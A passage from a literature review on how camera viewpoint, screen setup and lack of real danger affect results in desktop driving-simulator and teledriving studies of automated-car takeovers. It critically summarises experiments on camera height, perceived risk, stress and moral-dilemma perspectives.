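The largest experiment on camera height comes from research on teledriving, in which a person at a desk drives a real car through its cameras. Much like someone in a desktop simulator, a teledriver has a screen, a wheel and a chair that does not move. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham (2024) tested whether teledrivers do better with a camera on the roof than with one at the driver's eye level.

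They tested 148 students, four times as many as in the largest earlier study they list. The students used a desktop simulator with three 27-inch monitors, pedals and a Logitech G920 force-feedback gaming wheel. Each student drove a one-kilometre city route twice, once with the camera at the driver's eye level, 1.4 metres above the road, and once with it on the roof, at 2.0 metres and tilted slightly downwards. Half the students started with each view. The route contained 12 challenges, including turns, a work zone with oncoming traffic and a pedestrian who crossed unexpectedly.

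This roof view was not a full third-person view, because the camera sat on top of the car instead of behind it and only the front of the car was visible. It still showed more of the kerbs on both sides, and less of the horizon, than the view from the driver's position.

Students finished the route faster with the view from the roof, averaging 213 seconds compared with 246. The researchers estimate the reduction at 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 18%. The difference was significant in eight of the 12 challenges. Of the other four, two required everyone to wait for a pedestrian, and two were left turns at junctions where drivers first had to check that they could go.

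Musicant and colleagues recorded 20 collisions with the roof view and 19 with the driver's view, too few to establish their conclusion that the roof view does not compromise safety. They estimate that the collision risk with the roof view was 1.08 times the risk with the driver's view, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 2.04, so the roof view could have done anything from cutting the risk by about two-fifths to doubling it.

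The evidence on braking and steering is somewhat stronger. Across the whole route, hard braking and hard steering were about equally common with both views. Students steered or braked harder with the roof view in five of the eight turns, which the researchers attribute to taking the turns faster. At one pedestrian crossing, they braked slightly more gently with the roof view, peaking at 2.9 m/s² compared with 3.2 m/s². They also took fewer wrong turns with the roof view, six compared with ten, but the difference was not significant.

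After each drive, the students rated their workload on six scales from 1 to 9. They reported less mental demand and frustration when they drove with the roof view, though the differences were smaller than half a point. Ratings on the other four scales, including effort and time pressure, did not differ significantly.

The practice session may have favoured the roof view. All the students practised on the simulator for about five minutes beforehand, but only with the roof view, because they already knew the driver's view from real cars.

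The students may have driven faster because seeing the kerbs and the front of the car let them steer more confidently. They may also have underestimated their speed. Raising the camera from 1.4 to 2.0 metres makes the road appear to flow past 30% more slowly, so students who kept that flow constant would have driven 43% faster, but their average speed rose by only about 15%. Musicant and colleagues mention underestimated speed as a possibility but did not test it, and nobody asked the students how fast they thought they were going, so any link is an inference.

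Van Erp and Padmos's results count against reduced optic flow as the main explanation. According to Musicant and colleagues, van Erp and Padmos used roof cameras 1.7 or 2.8 metres above the ground. The higher camera reduces the flow by 39% compared with the lower one, yet the effect on speed was small.

### Why obstacles seem to approach more slowly from behind

A camera behind the car is also further from everything in front of the car. An obstacle of width w at distance d from the camera fills an angle of about w/d radians in the picture. As the car approaches at speed v, this angle grows at a rate of about w × v/d². Drivers can tell from this growth that a collision is coming. Because the rate depends on the square of the distance, moving the camera back a few metres makes the growth much slower when the obstacle is close.

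When a driver travelling at 50 km/h is 20 metres from a stopped car 1.8 metres wide, the car's image grows by 3.6° per second from the driver's viewpoint. From a camera 6 metres further back, the same car is 26 metres away and its image grows by 2.1° per second, 59% as fast. The table gives the same comparison for other distances.

| Distance from driver | Distance from camera | Growth of image, compared with driver's view |
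|---|---|---|
| 194 m | 200 m | 94% |
| 50 m | 56 m | 80% |
| 20 m | 26 m | 59% |
| 10 m | 16 m | 39% |

The first row is the distance at which the Delft experiments with a seven-second warning gave the takeover request. At that distance, the two views are almost equivalent. They differ greatly only in the last few car lengths, where a participant decides how hard to brake or when to swerve.

The size of an image divided by its rate of growth gives the time left before contact, and people can use this ratio without knowing the distance or the speed. When the camera is behind the car, however, the ratio gives the time until the camera would reach the obstacle. In the example, this is 1.87 seconds, but the driver's seat would reach it in 1.44 seconds and the front bumper even sooner. The error is larger at lower speeds because the camera takes longer to cover the extra 6 metres. Participants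 can correct for the error by watching the gap between their front bumper and the obstacle, which the outside view often shows.

The height of the camera pulls judgement the other way. Bernhard and Hecht explain that people can estimate the distance D to an object on the ground from their eye height H and the angle α between the horizon and the base of the object:

D = H / tan α

From a camera 3 metres high, the base of an obstacle 26 metres away appears 6.6° below the horizon. A viewer who assumed a normal eye height of 1.2 metres would judge from this angle that the obstacle was only 10.4 metres away. The camera's height should therefore make obstacles look nearer, although its extra distance from them makes their approach look slower.

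Bernhard and Hecht tested how the height of a rear-view camera affects distance estimates, using still pictures. In their second experiment, 30 students looked at computer-drawn scenes for three seconds each and estimated the distance to a car or truck behind them. The camera was at one of five heights from 5 centimetres to 2.55 metres, and the true distance ranged from 13 to 78 metres. Lower cameras led people to overestimate the distance and higher ones led them to underestimate it, most clearly at short range. When part of the student's own car was in the picture, the effect nearly disappeared.

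This result is encouraging for third-person views, which always show the participant's own car. Bernhard and Hecht suggest that seeing the car helps people work out how high the camera is. But students also judged the distance from the car's rear end when it was visible and from their own viewpoint when it was not. Either seeing the car or judging from a different point could explain the result.

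Their first experiment also shows that these effects can be fragile. Twenty students sat in a parked Volkswagen Polo and judged photographs showing the Polo and two cars behind it. This time a low camera made distances look shorter, the opposite of the prediction. According to Musicant and colleagues, the results of a later driving-simulator experiment, *A Case for Raising the Camera* (2023), also conflicted with the 2021 study's findings on low cameras.

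Errors in judging distance matter because drivers rely on distance even when the time until another car reaches them would be a better guide. Bernhard, Oberfeld and Hecht (2022), in *Rear-view perception in driving*, found that drivers give special weight to distance when they look behind them and choose a gap to move into. A driver who relies on distance may cut in front of a car that is far away but approaching fast. Participants who take over from the automated car and must change lanes also have to choose a gap.

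### What the outside view adds

A third-person view gives participants information they would otherwise have to look for or guess. Suppose two cameras each have a 60° horizontal field of view, one at the driver's eyes and the other 6 metres further back. A car in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, enters the driver's view only when it is 6 metres ahead. The camera further back shows it as soon as it draws level with the driver. If the car is overtaking 20 km/h faster than the participant, it appears about 1.1 seconds earlier in that camera's view. Drivers of real cars would check a mirror or turn their heads, but participants using a single monitor cannot see more of the road by turning.

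The higher camera can also show the road beyond other cars. A car 1.5 metres tall hides the lane in front of it from a driver whose eyes are at 1.2 metres, except for what shows through its windows. If that car is 20 metres ahead, a camera 3 metres high and 6 metres behind the driver shows the road again from about 50 metres ahead. In a takeover experiment where the car in front suddenly changes lanes to reveal a stopped vehicle, participants with this view might see the stopped vehicle before the lane change, which would make their reactions look faster than a real driver's.

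Steering through a narrow space becomes easier too, because participants can see the clearance on each side of the car. In a first-person view, they have to learn where the car's corners are without seeing them. Musicant and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one with a simulated off-road vehicle and one with a robot, in which people finished faster when they could see the vehicle they were controlling on screen. The people driving the robot also had fewer collisions.

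A camera outside the car changes how steering looks. If the camera is fixed 6 metres behind the driver's eyes, a turn of 5° swings it about half a metre sideways. Many games reduce this swing by letting the camera follow with a delay, so the car turns in the picture before the scenery does. In a real car, the driver's whole view turns at once. A participant watching from behind might notice an automated car's small steering corrections sooner or later than its driver would, depending on how the program moves the camera. The outside view may also make participants feel less involved, since Denisova and Cairns (2015) found that people playing a role-playing game were more immersed in first person than in third.

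Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, tested raised views with a real vehicle. Eighteen people, mostly students, played the role of teledrivers. They watched a 24-inch monitor and used a radio controller to steer a car-sized electric vehicle around a course in a car park. The course was about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide, and included a parking space, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line. Like people in a desktop simulator, they could not feel the vehicle move.

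Each person drove the course with each of three displays. The first showed video from a front camera and two side cameras, all 0.6 metres above the ground. The second showed the points measured by a laser scanner (LiDAR), drawn as if seen from 7 metres above the vehicle, looking 30° downwards. The third combined the front video with a LiDAR view from directly above.

| Display | Time per lap | Collisions per lap | Distance from stop line |
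|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm |
| Raised laser view | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm |
| Front video and overhead laser view | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm |

Among these measures, Kuczma and colleagues report a significant difference only in lap time, between the combined display and the raised laser view. They conclude that the combined display "maximizes safety margins", but the collision counts do not support this because they did not differ significantly.

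Participants preferred the combined display. They gave it 78 out of 100 for usability, compared with 65 for the cameras and 51 for the raised laser view. They also reported less workload with it than with the raised laser view, though not significantly less than with the cameras. But the displays differed in more than their viewpoint. The laser pictures lacked the natural colours and surfaces of video, and the cameras were at knee height. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment how an ordinary third-person picture compares with an ordinary view from the driver's seat.

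### How wide a picture fits on the screen

Widening the camera's view also shows more of the surroundings, but it makes everything smaller on the same screen. If the program draws a view 90° wide on a single monitor that fills about 46° of the participant's vision, objects in the middle of the screen appear at 43% of their natural size.

Van Erp and Padmos measured the effects of a wider field of view and a smaller image in simulated and real driving. Widening the field of view from 50° to 100° helped drivers control the car's sideways position. Showing the scene at half its natural size made them hold their course less steadily and overestimate both speed and distance. On a single monitor, widening the view also shrinks the scene, so a researcher can hardly improve drivers' control without introducing these errors.

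A shrunken picture raises perceived speed and a high camera lowers it, so the first may offset part of the second. Experimenters cannot rely on the two errors cancelling, because their sizes depend on the monitor, the program's settings and the seat position, and few participants sit exactly where the experimenter's calculation assumes.

Extra monitors avoid this trade-off and can change how people respond to danger. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* (2021) describes an experiment in which Alberti and colleagues (2014) compared one monitor with three. Drivers had fewer accidents with three. Experienced drivers also drove more slowly and slowed down earlier for possible hazards, while novices drove at much the same speed with either display. Researchers who use one monitor might therefore underestimate how much experience affects the way people handle hazards.

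In an earlier experiment by Shahar and colleagues, people who watched driving videos responded to hazards faster with three screens, even when the side screens showed nothing relevant to the hazard. Both teams suggest that a wider picture feels more real and so encourages people to scan the road naturally, but neither measured whether it felt more real.

### Three views of the same junction

The most direct comparison of first-person, third-person and bird's-eye views comes from a study of people who help an automated vehicle remotely. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness and mental workload*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested 37 people aged 20 to 55 at the German Aerospace Center. Each participant used a 49-inch monitor and acted as a remote assistant for a driverless shuttle. Participants had no steering wheel because a remote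 assistant gives the vehicle permission to act but doesn't drive it.

In every trial, the shuttle stopped at a city junction where the traffic lights had failed. It had to turn left across two lanes of oncoming cars, as well as cyclists and pedestrians. The participant waited for a safe gap in the traffic and pressed a button to start the turn. The researchers combined each of the three views with clear weather or fog, and with or without boxes drawn around the relevant road users. Each participant saw all 12 combinations twice.

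The camera view made very little difference on average. Its effect on decision time was statistically significant but explained less than 1% of the variation. People took 23.8 seconds to decide with the bird's-eye view and 26.9 seconds with the third-person view, and no other pair of views differed significantly. Schrank and colleagues report that faster decisions were associated with more collisions, so a quicker decision was not necessarily a better one.

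Averaged over all conditions, the view had no significant effect on collisions, distance from oncoming vehicles, mental workload, usability ratings or situation awareness (how well people understand what is happening around them). The p-value for collisions was 0.06, which is weak evidence that the view made no difference. The averages also hide what happened in fog. The table shows the results in fog without the boxes, using the researchers' names for the views. Situation awareness scores come from a questionnaire and can range from −14 to 46.

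| View, as named in the results | Collision rate | Distance to nearest oncoming vehicle | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 0.36 | 18.6 m | 12.0 |
| Third-person | 0.65 | 15.4 m | 8.8 |
| Bird's-eye | 0.23 | 22.5 m | 11.2 |

Some participants had collision rates as high as 1.5, presumably because a car could hit several road users in one turn. With the boxes switched on, the average rate in fog fell to 0.12 for all three views, and the distances rose to between 25 and 27 metres. The view's effect on collisions, distance, situation awareness and usability depended on both fog and boxes, but its effect on workload and decision time did not. Schrank and colleagues conclude that the view hardly matters as long as people can see the relevant road users. However, the boxes slowed decisions, raising the average time from 23.5 to 28.3 seconds.

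The paper seems to have swapped the labels for two views in its list of camera positions. It defines a bird's-eye view as one from above, usually at a right angle to the ground, and a third-person view as one from above and behind. But the "bird's-eye" camera in the list is 7 metres high, 12 metres behind the front of the shuttle and tilted 30° downwards, while the "third-person" camera is 30 metres high and points straight down.

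The other figures in the list support this. A camera 30 metres up with a 110° field of view covers about 43 metres of road in each direction. The camera here was 26.7 metres ahead of the shuttle, so it would show oncoming traffic up to 69.5 metres away, which is the distance in the list. According to a note, the researchers rotated the bird's-eye picture by 90°, but the rotation appears under the third-person heading.

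It is less clear whether the results contain the same mix-up. If they do, the overhead view did worst in fog and the view from behind did best. This would fit the camera's height, because people could see only 25 metres in the fog and the overhead camera was 30 metres above the road. In the discussion, the researchers also advise caution with the bird's-eye view because of its "lower performance", although that view has the best collision rate and distance in the table above. But elsewhere in the discussion they name the third-person view as the weak one in fog. Until they clarify the labels, this study is not a sound basis for choosing between the two raised views.

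The same uncertainty affects the difference in decision time, but not the first-person results. However, the first-person camera was 3.2 metres above the road and tilted 13.6° downwards, which suits a shuttle bus more than a car. It was well above the "roof" camera that Musicant and colleagues used.

According to the camera list, the overhead camera revealed oncoming traffic at 69.5 metres, compared with 116 metres for the other two. At 40 km/h, that leaves 6.3 seconds to judge an approaching car instead of 10.4. But the overhead camera showed pedestrians earlier than the first-person camera did. They came into view nearly 16 metres before the point where their path would cross the shuttle's, rather than almost 8 metres past it.

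### From manual driving to automated cars

Bateman, Doucette and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of view, input device, and track width on video game driving*, ran three studies of overhead, first-person and third-person views in racing games, and considered how the effect of the view depended on task difficulty and the controls. The view significantly affected how well people drove, but not in the way that conventional wisdom about games would suggest. Designers' and players' hunches are therefore weak grounds for choosing a view in an experiment.

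The best view probably depends on the task. Schrank and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a first-person view worked better for finding a route, while a third-person view worked better when people needed to understand the whole scene. They also cite Boker and Lanir (2023), who found that people recognise objects less easily from directly above.

None of these studies varied the view while people supervised a moving automated car or took over from it. Musicant et al., Bateman et al. and Kuczma et al. studied people who were already steering, and participants at the German Aerospace Center gave instructions to a stopped vehicle. Predictions about how the view affects takeovers therefore rest only on the geometry and some informed guesses.

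Those guesses depend on what the driver must do after the takeover request. If drivers have to change lanes, a third-person view could make them faster than they would be in a car, because the next lane is already visible. If they have to brake for an obstacle, they might start at about the same time but brake too late or too gently near the end, when the image of the obstacle grows much more slowly than it would from the driver's seat. A laboratory that used a camera behind the car to compare braking with lane changes could find a difference partly caused by the camera's position.

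## Do people feel at risk in front of a screen, and does the viewpoint matter?

A participant at a desktop simulator knows that a crash on the screen cannot hurt them. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose an automated car settles 10 metres behind a lorry at motorway speed. The person in the driver's seat may judge the gap dangerous, feel frightened and brake. These reactions usually come together in a real car, but each can occur alone. People on a roller coaster feel frightened while judging that they are safe, and a driver may brake for a ball in the road before feeling anything.

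People should judge danger on a screen much as they would on the road, because they can see most of the evidence, such as the speed and the gap. Their practised reactions may also be similar, as long as they can see the obstacle and find the brake. Whether they would feel as afraid is less certain, because fear depends at least partly on believing that harm is possible. Researchers use "perceived risk" for both the judgement and the feeling, and a single rating often mixes them.

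### Judging danger from a picture

People judge risk by combining how likely an accident seems with how bad it would be. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), crowdsourced participants rated real videos of automated cars. Their risk ratings depended mainly on how dangerous a possible accident seemed (a regression coefficient of 0.77) and less on how likely it seemed (0.30). The videos could not hurt the viewers, so they were presumably imagining the consequences for somebody in the car, which people can do in front of any screen.

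Researchers can now collect ratings of perceived risk in bulk. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them rate short video clips on a slider from 0 to 10. The final sample contained 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people. The researchers also tested whether the ratings changed with the details of the scripted scenarios. This can show that people distinguish more dangerous scenes from less dangerous ones, but not that someone in the car would give the same ratings.

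Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014), in *What's the Risk?*, compared the risk people felt in front of a screen with the risk they felt in a real car, for manual driving on rural roads in New Zealand. They seated 69 people in a complete BMW in front of a projection screen and showed them video filmed from the driver's position. The participants turned the steering wheel to match the road and used a thumbwheel to report how safe or unsafe they felt, from 1 to 10. Afterwards they rated still photographs of 12 places from the video. Another 14 people drove about 180 km in a real car and gave spoken ratings at 13 of the places in the video.

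An eye-tracking experiment in the same paper came closest to a desktop simulator. Nine people rated the video on a flat screen 93 cm wide, with a steering wheel in front of them and no car around them. The table shows how well the settings agreed.

| Settings compared | Places | Correlation | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and video, both in the BMW | 12 | 0.93 | 3.74 and 3.52 |
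| Video on a flat screen and in the BMW | 20 | 0.78 | 3.49 and 3.41 |
| Video in the BMW and the real road | 13 | 0.79 | 4.03 and 3.44 |

People largely agreed across the settings on which places were riskier, and they made some of the same mistakes in each. Participants in the BMW gave low ratings to places with ditches and power poles close to the road, compared with an engineering score of each road's danger. The people who drove the real roads never mentioned ditches or poles when they explained their ratings.

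The average ratings agreed less well. Unexpectedly, people rated the roads as 0.59 points riskier on the screen, where they were safe, than in a moving car. Charlton and colleagues report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.26), but their test treated the two sets of 13 places as unrelated. Comparing each place with itself is more sensitive and, based on the published averages, standard deviations and correlation, gives a p-value of about 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 1.2 points, so the screen may well have raised the ratings.

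The drivers later watched video of their own drives and could change the ratings they had already given. Their average rating barely changed, from 3.44 to 3.41, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than a new, independent set of ratings would have been.

### Why the screen can make a road seem riskier

Drivers can slow down if a road worries them, but people watching a video cannot. In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) tested whether this control affects perceived risk by comparing three groups at the same 13 places. Thirteen people drove, ten rode as passengers with a research assistant at the wheel, and 14 watched video clips from a chair in front of a flat screen. The video group gave the highest risk ratings and the drivers the lowest, a significant difference (p = 0.021). The passengers' ratings fell in between and did not differ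 significantly from either group's.

The drivers resemble those of the 2014 experiment in their car, route and average age, so the two results may share some data. If so, they are not fully independent confirmations.

The passengers are the most relevant group for research on automated cars, since a person in an automated car is also being driven. Their average ratings were close to the observers', which supports using screens. But passengers rated easy, straight roads as clearly less risky than narrow, winding ones, whereas the observers' ratings of the two kinds of road did not differ significantly. Starkey and Charlton suggest that the video may not have conveyed the feel of the road. However, they had sorted the places by whether the three groups disagreed about them, which exaggerates the contrast, and ten passengers are too few for a firm conclusion.

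Even imagined control can change people's choices. Starkey and Charlton describe an experiment by Horswill and McKenna (1999) in which everyone watched the same driving video and chose a speed. People who imagined driving chose to go about 10 km/h faster than the car in the video, while those who imagined being a passenger chose about 6 km/h faster. A researcher who tells participants at a desktop simulator "you are the driver" may therefore get bolder choices than one who says "the car is driving you".

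A German experiment on following distance also found a tendency to rate gaps as more critical in simulated settings. In *Comparing the Perception of Critical Longitudinal Distances*, Purucker, Rüger and colleagues assigned 30 people each to a moving-base simulator, a real car on a test track and a hybrid called Vehicle in the Loop. In the hybrid, people drove a real car on a test track wearing a headset that showed only a virtual world, so they felt real motion but saw simulated traffic. Everyone followed another car at 50 km/h with gaps of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 seconds (about 10, 21 and 31 metres) and rated how critical each gap was.

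People rated shorter gaps as more critical. For the same gap, the odds of a more critical rating were about 2.6 times as high in the hybrid as in the moving-base simulator. This difference was about as large as the effect of shortening the gap by 0.35 seconds, or 5 metres. Ratings also tended to be more critical in the simulator than on the test track, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

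The hybrid reproduced the car's motion perfectly and still produced the most critical ratings, so missing motion cannot be the main reason for the exaggeration. The headset's picture is a likelier cause. A desktop monitor might affect ratings differently.

Purucker and colleagues conclude that both simulated settings had relative validity. Their statistical model does not test this, because it assumes that an extra second of distance has the same effect in all three settings. It supports only the weaker finding that people in each setting could tell a short gap from a long one.

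### Feeling endangered

Simulator researchers often approach fear through presence, the feeling of being in the simulated place rather than in front of a screen. *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality* (Slater, Spanlang and colleagues, 2010) links this illusion to perceiving with the body much as in real life, for example by turning the head to look around. A person who turns their head at a desktop simulator sees the laboratory. Presence may be necessary for fear but is different from it, since people can feel that they are standing in a virtual street while knowing that the traffic can't hurt them.

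Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) made the most informative comparison of fear in a simulator and a real car, *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*. They tested 41 people on a private track and in a copy of it in a moving-base simulator. The simulator had half a Citroën cab, a 160° picture and a platform that could slide within an area of 10 by 5.5 metres. Twice in each drive, 6 km apart, a gym ball one metre across suddenly rolled across the road just in front of participants as they drove at 60 km/h.

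When drivers had to avoid a ball, they braked 20% more often in the simulator than in the real car on a track, but they showed signs of stress only in the real car. There, their heart rate rose by 5 beats per minute, they took 2 more breaths per minute, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, increased. Drivers also rated several aspects of presence lower in the simulator.

The order of the tests is a weakness, because 28 participants drove the real car first and the simulator a few weeks later, so they might have remembered the ball. The researchers presented the sessions as two unrelated studies. They also tested 13 people who drove only the simulator, to check whether the order had biased the results.

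Gemonet and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which heart rate and skin conductance rose during stressful events only in real vehicles, and a third that found identical heart rates in both settings. By contrast, *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stressful driving raised heart rate by similar amounts in simulator and real-vehicle studies. But results varied widely within both groups, and the studies may have used different kinds of stress. For example, a near-collision in a simulator could produce the same change in heart rate as ordinary city traffic on the road. The gym-ball experiment is better evidence because the event was the same in both settings.

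If the ball did not produce a stress reaction in a simulator with a moving platform and a wide picture, it is unlikely to produce one on a desk monitor. This is an inference, since Gemonet and colleagues did not test a desktop simulator.

### Putting the participant's simulated life at stake

In 2016, a team from Stanford University and Renault argued that a test of trust in automation must put the participant at risk, at least in simulation. They define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome, so someone who risks nothing cannot show it. People may also say they trust a system and then act as if they don't, especially in emergencies that leave no time to think. Many earlier experiments used what the team calls a third-person frame, in which participants perceive no direct risk to themselves if the automation fails. In well-known examples, participants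 supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant.

The team recommends a first-person frame instead, in which the participant could "die" in the simulation by relying on the automation wrongly. They named their test the trust fall, after the exercise in which a person falls backwards into colleagues' arms. Participants first learn what the automated car can do, then face an emergency in which they must either let the car handle it or step in.

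In the experiment, 42 people aged 18 to 74 used a simulator with a full car. Half had a highly capable automated car, and half had a less capable one that needed help more often. After five easier situations, another car cut in sharply in front of them. The automation would always avoid a collision, but 30 participants (71%) took evasive action.

After each situation, participants said whether they had expected the computer to handle it. Of the 17 who had expected it to handle the final emergency, 15 stepped in, compared with 15 of the 25 who had not. This supports the claim that what people say can differ from what they do, though participants answered only after seeing what happened. The paper's text wrongly describes 13 of the 21 people with the more capable car as having held back and trusted it. The table lists those 13 as having intervened, which agrees with the total of 30 who stepped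 in.

The experiment cannot show that the first-person frame made the test better, because every participant had a simulated life at stake. The argument also depends on people in an immersive simulator reacting as if the threat were real. The gym-ball results support this for braking but contradict it for stress. Intervening is an ambiguous sign of distrust, since a driver might brake by reflex when another car cuts in.

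Work on moral dilemmas tests the frame more closely. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Luzuriaga and colleagues compared people who programmed a self-driving car with people who drove in a simulator. The programmers were more willing to endanger the car's occupants to save pedestrians. A threat to a simulated life can therefore affect choices even though nobody can really die. However, the two groups also differed in their tasks and in how much time they had to think.

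### A personal stake is not a camera position

The Stanford team's "third-person frame" describes a person's lack of stake in events, not the position of the camera. The observers in New Zealand saw the road from the driver's position but had no stake in what happened. A player in a racing game may watch the car from behind and still care a great deal about not crashing it. The argument for a first-person frame would therefore count against a third-person camera view only if moving the camera outside the car made participants feel that the danger no longer concerned them.

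Slater and colleagues tested something similar with a human body instead of a car. Twenty-four men wore headsets that showed a room where a woman stood beside a seated girl. For several minutes, some men saw the girl's body in place of their own, while the others saw the girl from next to her. Then each man's viewpoint rose to the ceiling, and he watched the woman slap the girl.

The hearts of the men who had been in the girl's position slowed more during the slap (p = 0.034), which the researchers interpret as a sign of aversion. Skin conductance did not differ significantly. Everyone watched the slap from the same overhead position, so the difference came from their earlier viewpoint. Participants who begin a drive in first-person view might therefore keep some sense of being in the car after the camera moves outside, but none of these studies tested this with driving.

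Other headset experiments also found stronger effects with a first-person view. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a systematic review, describes one by Fusaro and colleagues in which people saw a syringe, a caress or a ball reach either their own virtual hand or the hand of a figure in front of them. Sensations felt more intense, and skin conductance rose more, when the hand was their own, but the syringe was the most unpleasant of the three in both views. In *The building blocks of the full body ownership illusion*, nine people with a first-person view felt more strongly that a virtual body was theirs than nine with a third-person view (p = 0.004).

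These results may not transfer to a desktop simulator, where participants rarely see a virtual body from any viewpoint. Drivers of real cars also learn to treat the bodywork almost as part of themselves when they park. A camera behind the car shows that bodywork better than the driver's view does.

### What happens when game players switch views

Denisova and Cairns, in *First Person vs. Third Person Perspective in Digital Games*, randomly assigned 40 people to play the fantasy game *Skyrim* on an ordinary screen for 15 minutes, in either first-person or third-person view. First-person players scored 117.25 on an immersion questionnaire, compared with 107.10 for third-person players, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The difference held even among players who normally preferred the third-person view.

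The viewpoint affected how absorbed players were, how challenged they felt and how far they forgot the real world, but it had no significant effect on the parts of the questionnaire about emotional involvement and control. Fear is an emotion, so a higher immersion score does not show that first-person players felt more endangered. Denisova and Cairns also warn that other factors may matter more in racing games.

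Kim (2011), in *The Effects of Racing Game's Realistic Input Device and Point-of-View*, tested a racing game with equipment much like a desktop simulator. Fifty students in Seoul played *Need for Speed: Hot Pursuit 2* on a 20-inch television about a metre away, half with a Logitech gaming wheel and pedals and half with a gamepad. Each student played for five minutes in first-person view and five in third-person view, then rated their arousal on 1-to-7 scales between pairs of words such as "calm" and "excited".

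| Controls | First-person view | Third-person view |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming wheel | 5.46 | 5.04 |
| Gamepad | 5.49 | 5.54 |

Neither the view nor the controls had a significant effect on its own, but the effect of the view depended on the controls (p = 0.037). Moving the camera behind the car reduced arousal among students with the wheel and barely changed it among those with the gamepad. Kim suggests that a steering wheel reminds people of real driving, which they know only from inside a car, so the outside view doesn't match what their hands are doing.

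This is a reason, though not a strong one, to prefer a first-person view in a laboratory with a gaming wheel. Kim tested for the same kind of interaction in six measures and found a significant one only for arousal. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. Arousal in a street race is also closer to excitement than to fear.

### Seeing a dilemma as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer

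Kallioinen and colleagues studied whether people's viewpoint changes what they want a car to do when it must endanger somebody. In their first study, 184 people wore headsets and watched a car that either drove itself or had a human driver. They saw each dilemma as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer, then chose the more acceptable outcome. The scenes stopped just before impact.

Viewpoint clearly affected people's choices in only one of six dilemmas, where the car had to either hit two pedestrians or drive towards a cliff edge. Compared with participants who had the passenger's viewpoint, the odds of choosing the cliff were 5.3 times as high for those with an observer's viewpoint and 3.6 times as high for those with a pedestrian's. When a parked van replaced the cliff, almost everyone preferred the car to hit the van. People seem to have protected themselves mainly when their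 simulated death looked likely.

The viewpoint could also affect people's confidence even when it did not affect their choices. In a dilemma between a smaller group that included children and a larger group of adults, most people chose to endanger the adults whatever their viewpoint. But observers who made this choice rated their confidence at 36 out of 100, compared with 56 to 59 for pedestrians.

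The second study is more relevant to camera viewpoints on an ordinary screen. It showed 368 people simple animations online, with observers watching from a bird's-eye view. Viewpoint had no significant overall effect on whether people wanted the car to swerve, although it mattered in some combinations with the number of lives at risk and the type of driver. When swerving would endanger the person in the car, people with different viewpoints broadly agreed about self-driving cars but disagreed more about human drivers.

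Other experiments found stronger effects. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, report four experiments in which choices depended strongly on whether people took the perspective of a passenger, pedestrian or observer. People tended to protect themselves, but they gave more weight to the number of deaths as more lives were at stake. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which covers seven studies and more than ten thousand decisions, found that people spared the party whose perspective the researchers had emphasized. Asking people to think as observers did not necessarily remove the bias.

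These studies do not isolate the effect of the camera's position. In the work by Kallioinen and colleagues, switching from the passenger's view to the pedestrian's also changed whose life was in danger, and in the online study a written reminder told participants which viewpoint they had. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to move the camera from the driver's seat to a position behind the car while still telling participants that they are in the car.

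### Can people react properly without fear?

The best argument for desktop simulators is that many experiments don't need frightened participants. If a researcher wants to know which of two following distances seems more dangerous, a calm judgement may be enough. The New Zealand ratings support this for comparisons between roads, since ratings made on a screen and on the road had a correlation of about 0.8. They give less support for using a particular rating as a limit, for example to decide how closely an automated car may follow another. If people give more critical ratings on a screen, that limit will be too cautious.

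Fast reactions may not need fear either. A driver can move a foot to the brake in about a second, but sweating usually increases one to three seconds after the trigger. The gym-ball experiment fits this account because drivers in the simulator braked without showing stress. It doesn't show whether braking or stress came first in the real car, because Gemonet and colleagues averaged their measurements over 30 seconds, from 10 seconds before the ball appeared to 20 seconds after.

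But the same experiment shows that people who react without fear do not necessarily react as they would on the road. Drivers braked more often in the simulator, and the researchers question whether even moving-base simulators are valid for testing how drivers cope with hazards. Braking hard in a simulator is harmless, but in a real car it throws everyone forwards and may cause a skid or a collision from behind, so drivers have reasons to hold back.

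The defence of low-fidelity simulators is weakest for choices that people make slowly. Somebody supervising an automated car repeatedly decides whether to watch the road or glance at a phone. Each long glance in a real car carries a small risk of injury, while a crash in a desktop simulator causes embarrassment at worst. Simulator participants might therefore look away for longer than they would on the road, even if they judge the danger correctly and brake just as quickly once they see it.

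## Does missing motion or steering force change how people take back control?

How much motion matters in a takeover depends largely on what the car is doing when the alarm sounds. At a constant speed on a straight road, the driver feels little more than vibration and a moving-base simulator stands almost still, so a desktop simulator leaves out very little until the driver brakes or steers. In a curve, or while the car is slowing down, a real driver can already feel the car's motion before the alarm. The importance of steering force also depends on the situation, because the wheel is centred and lightly loaded on a straight road but turned and under load in a curve.

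### The steps of a takeover

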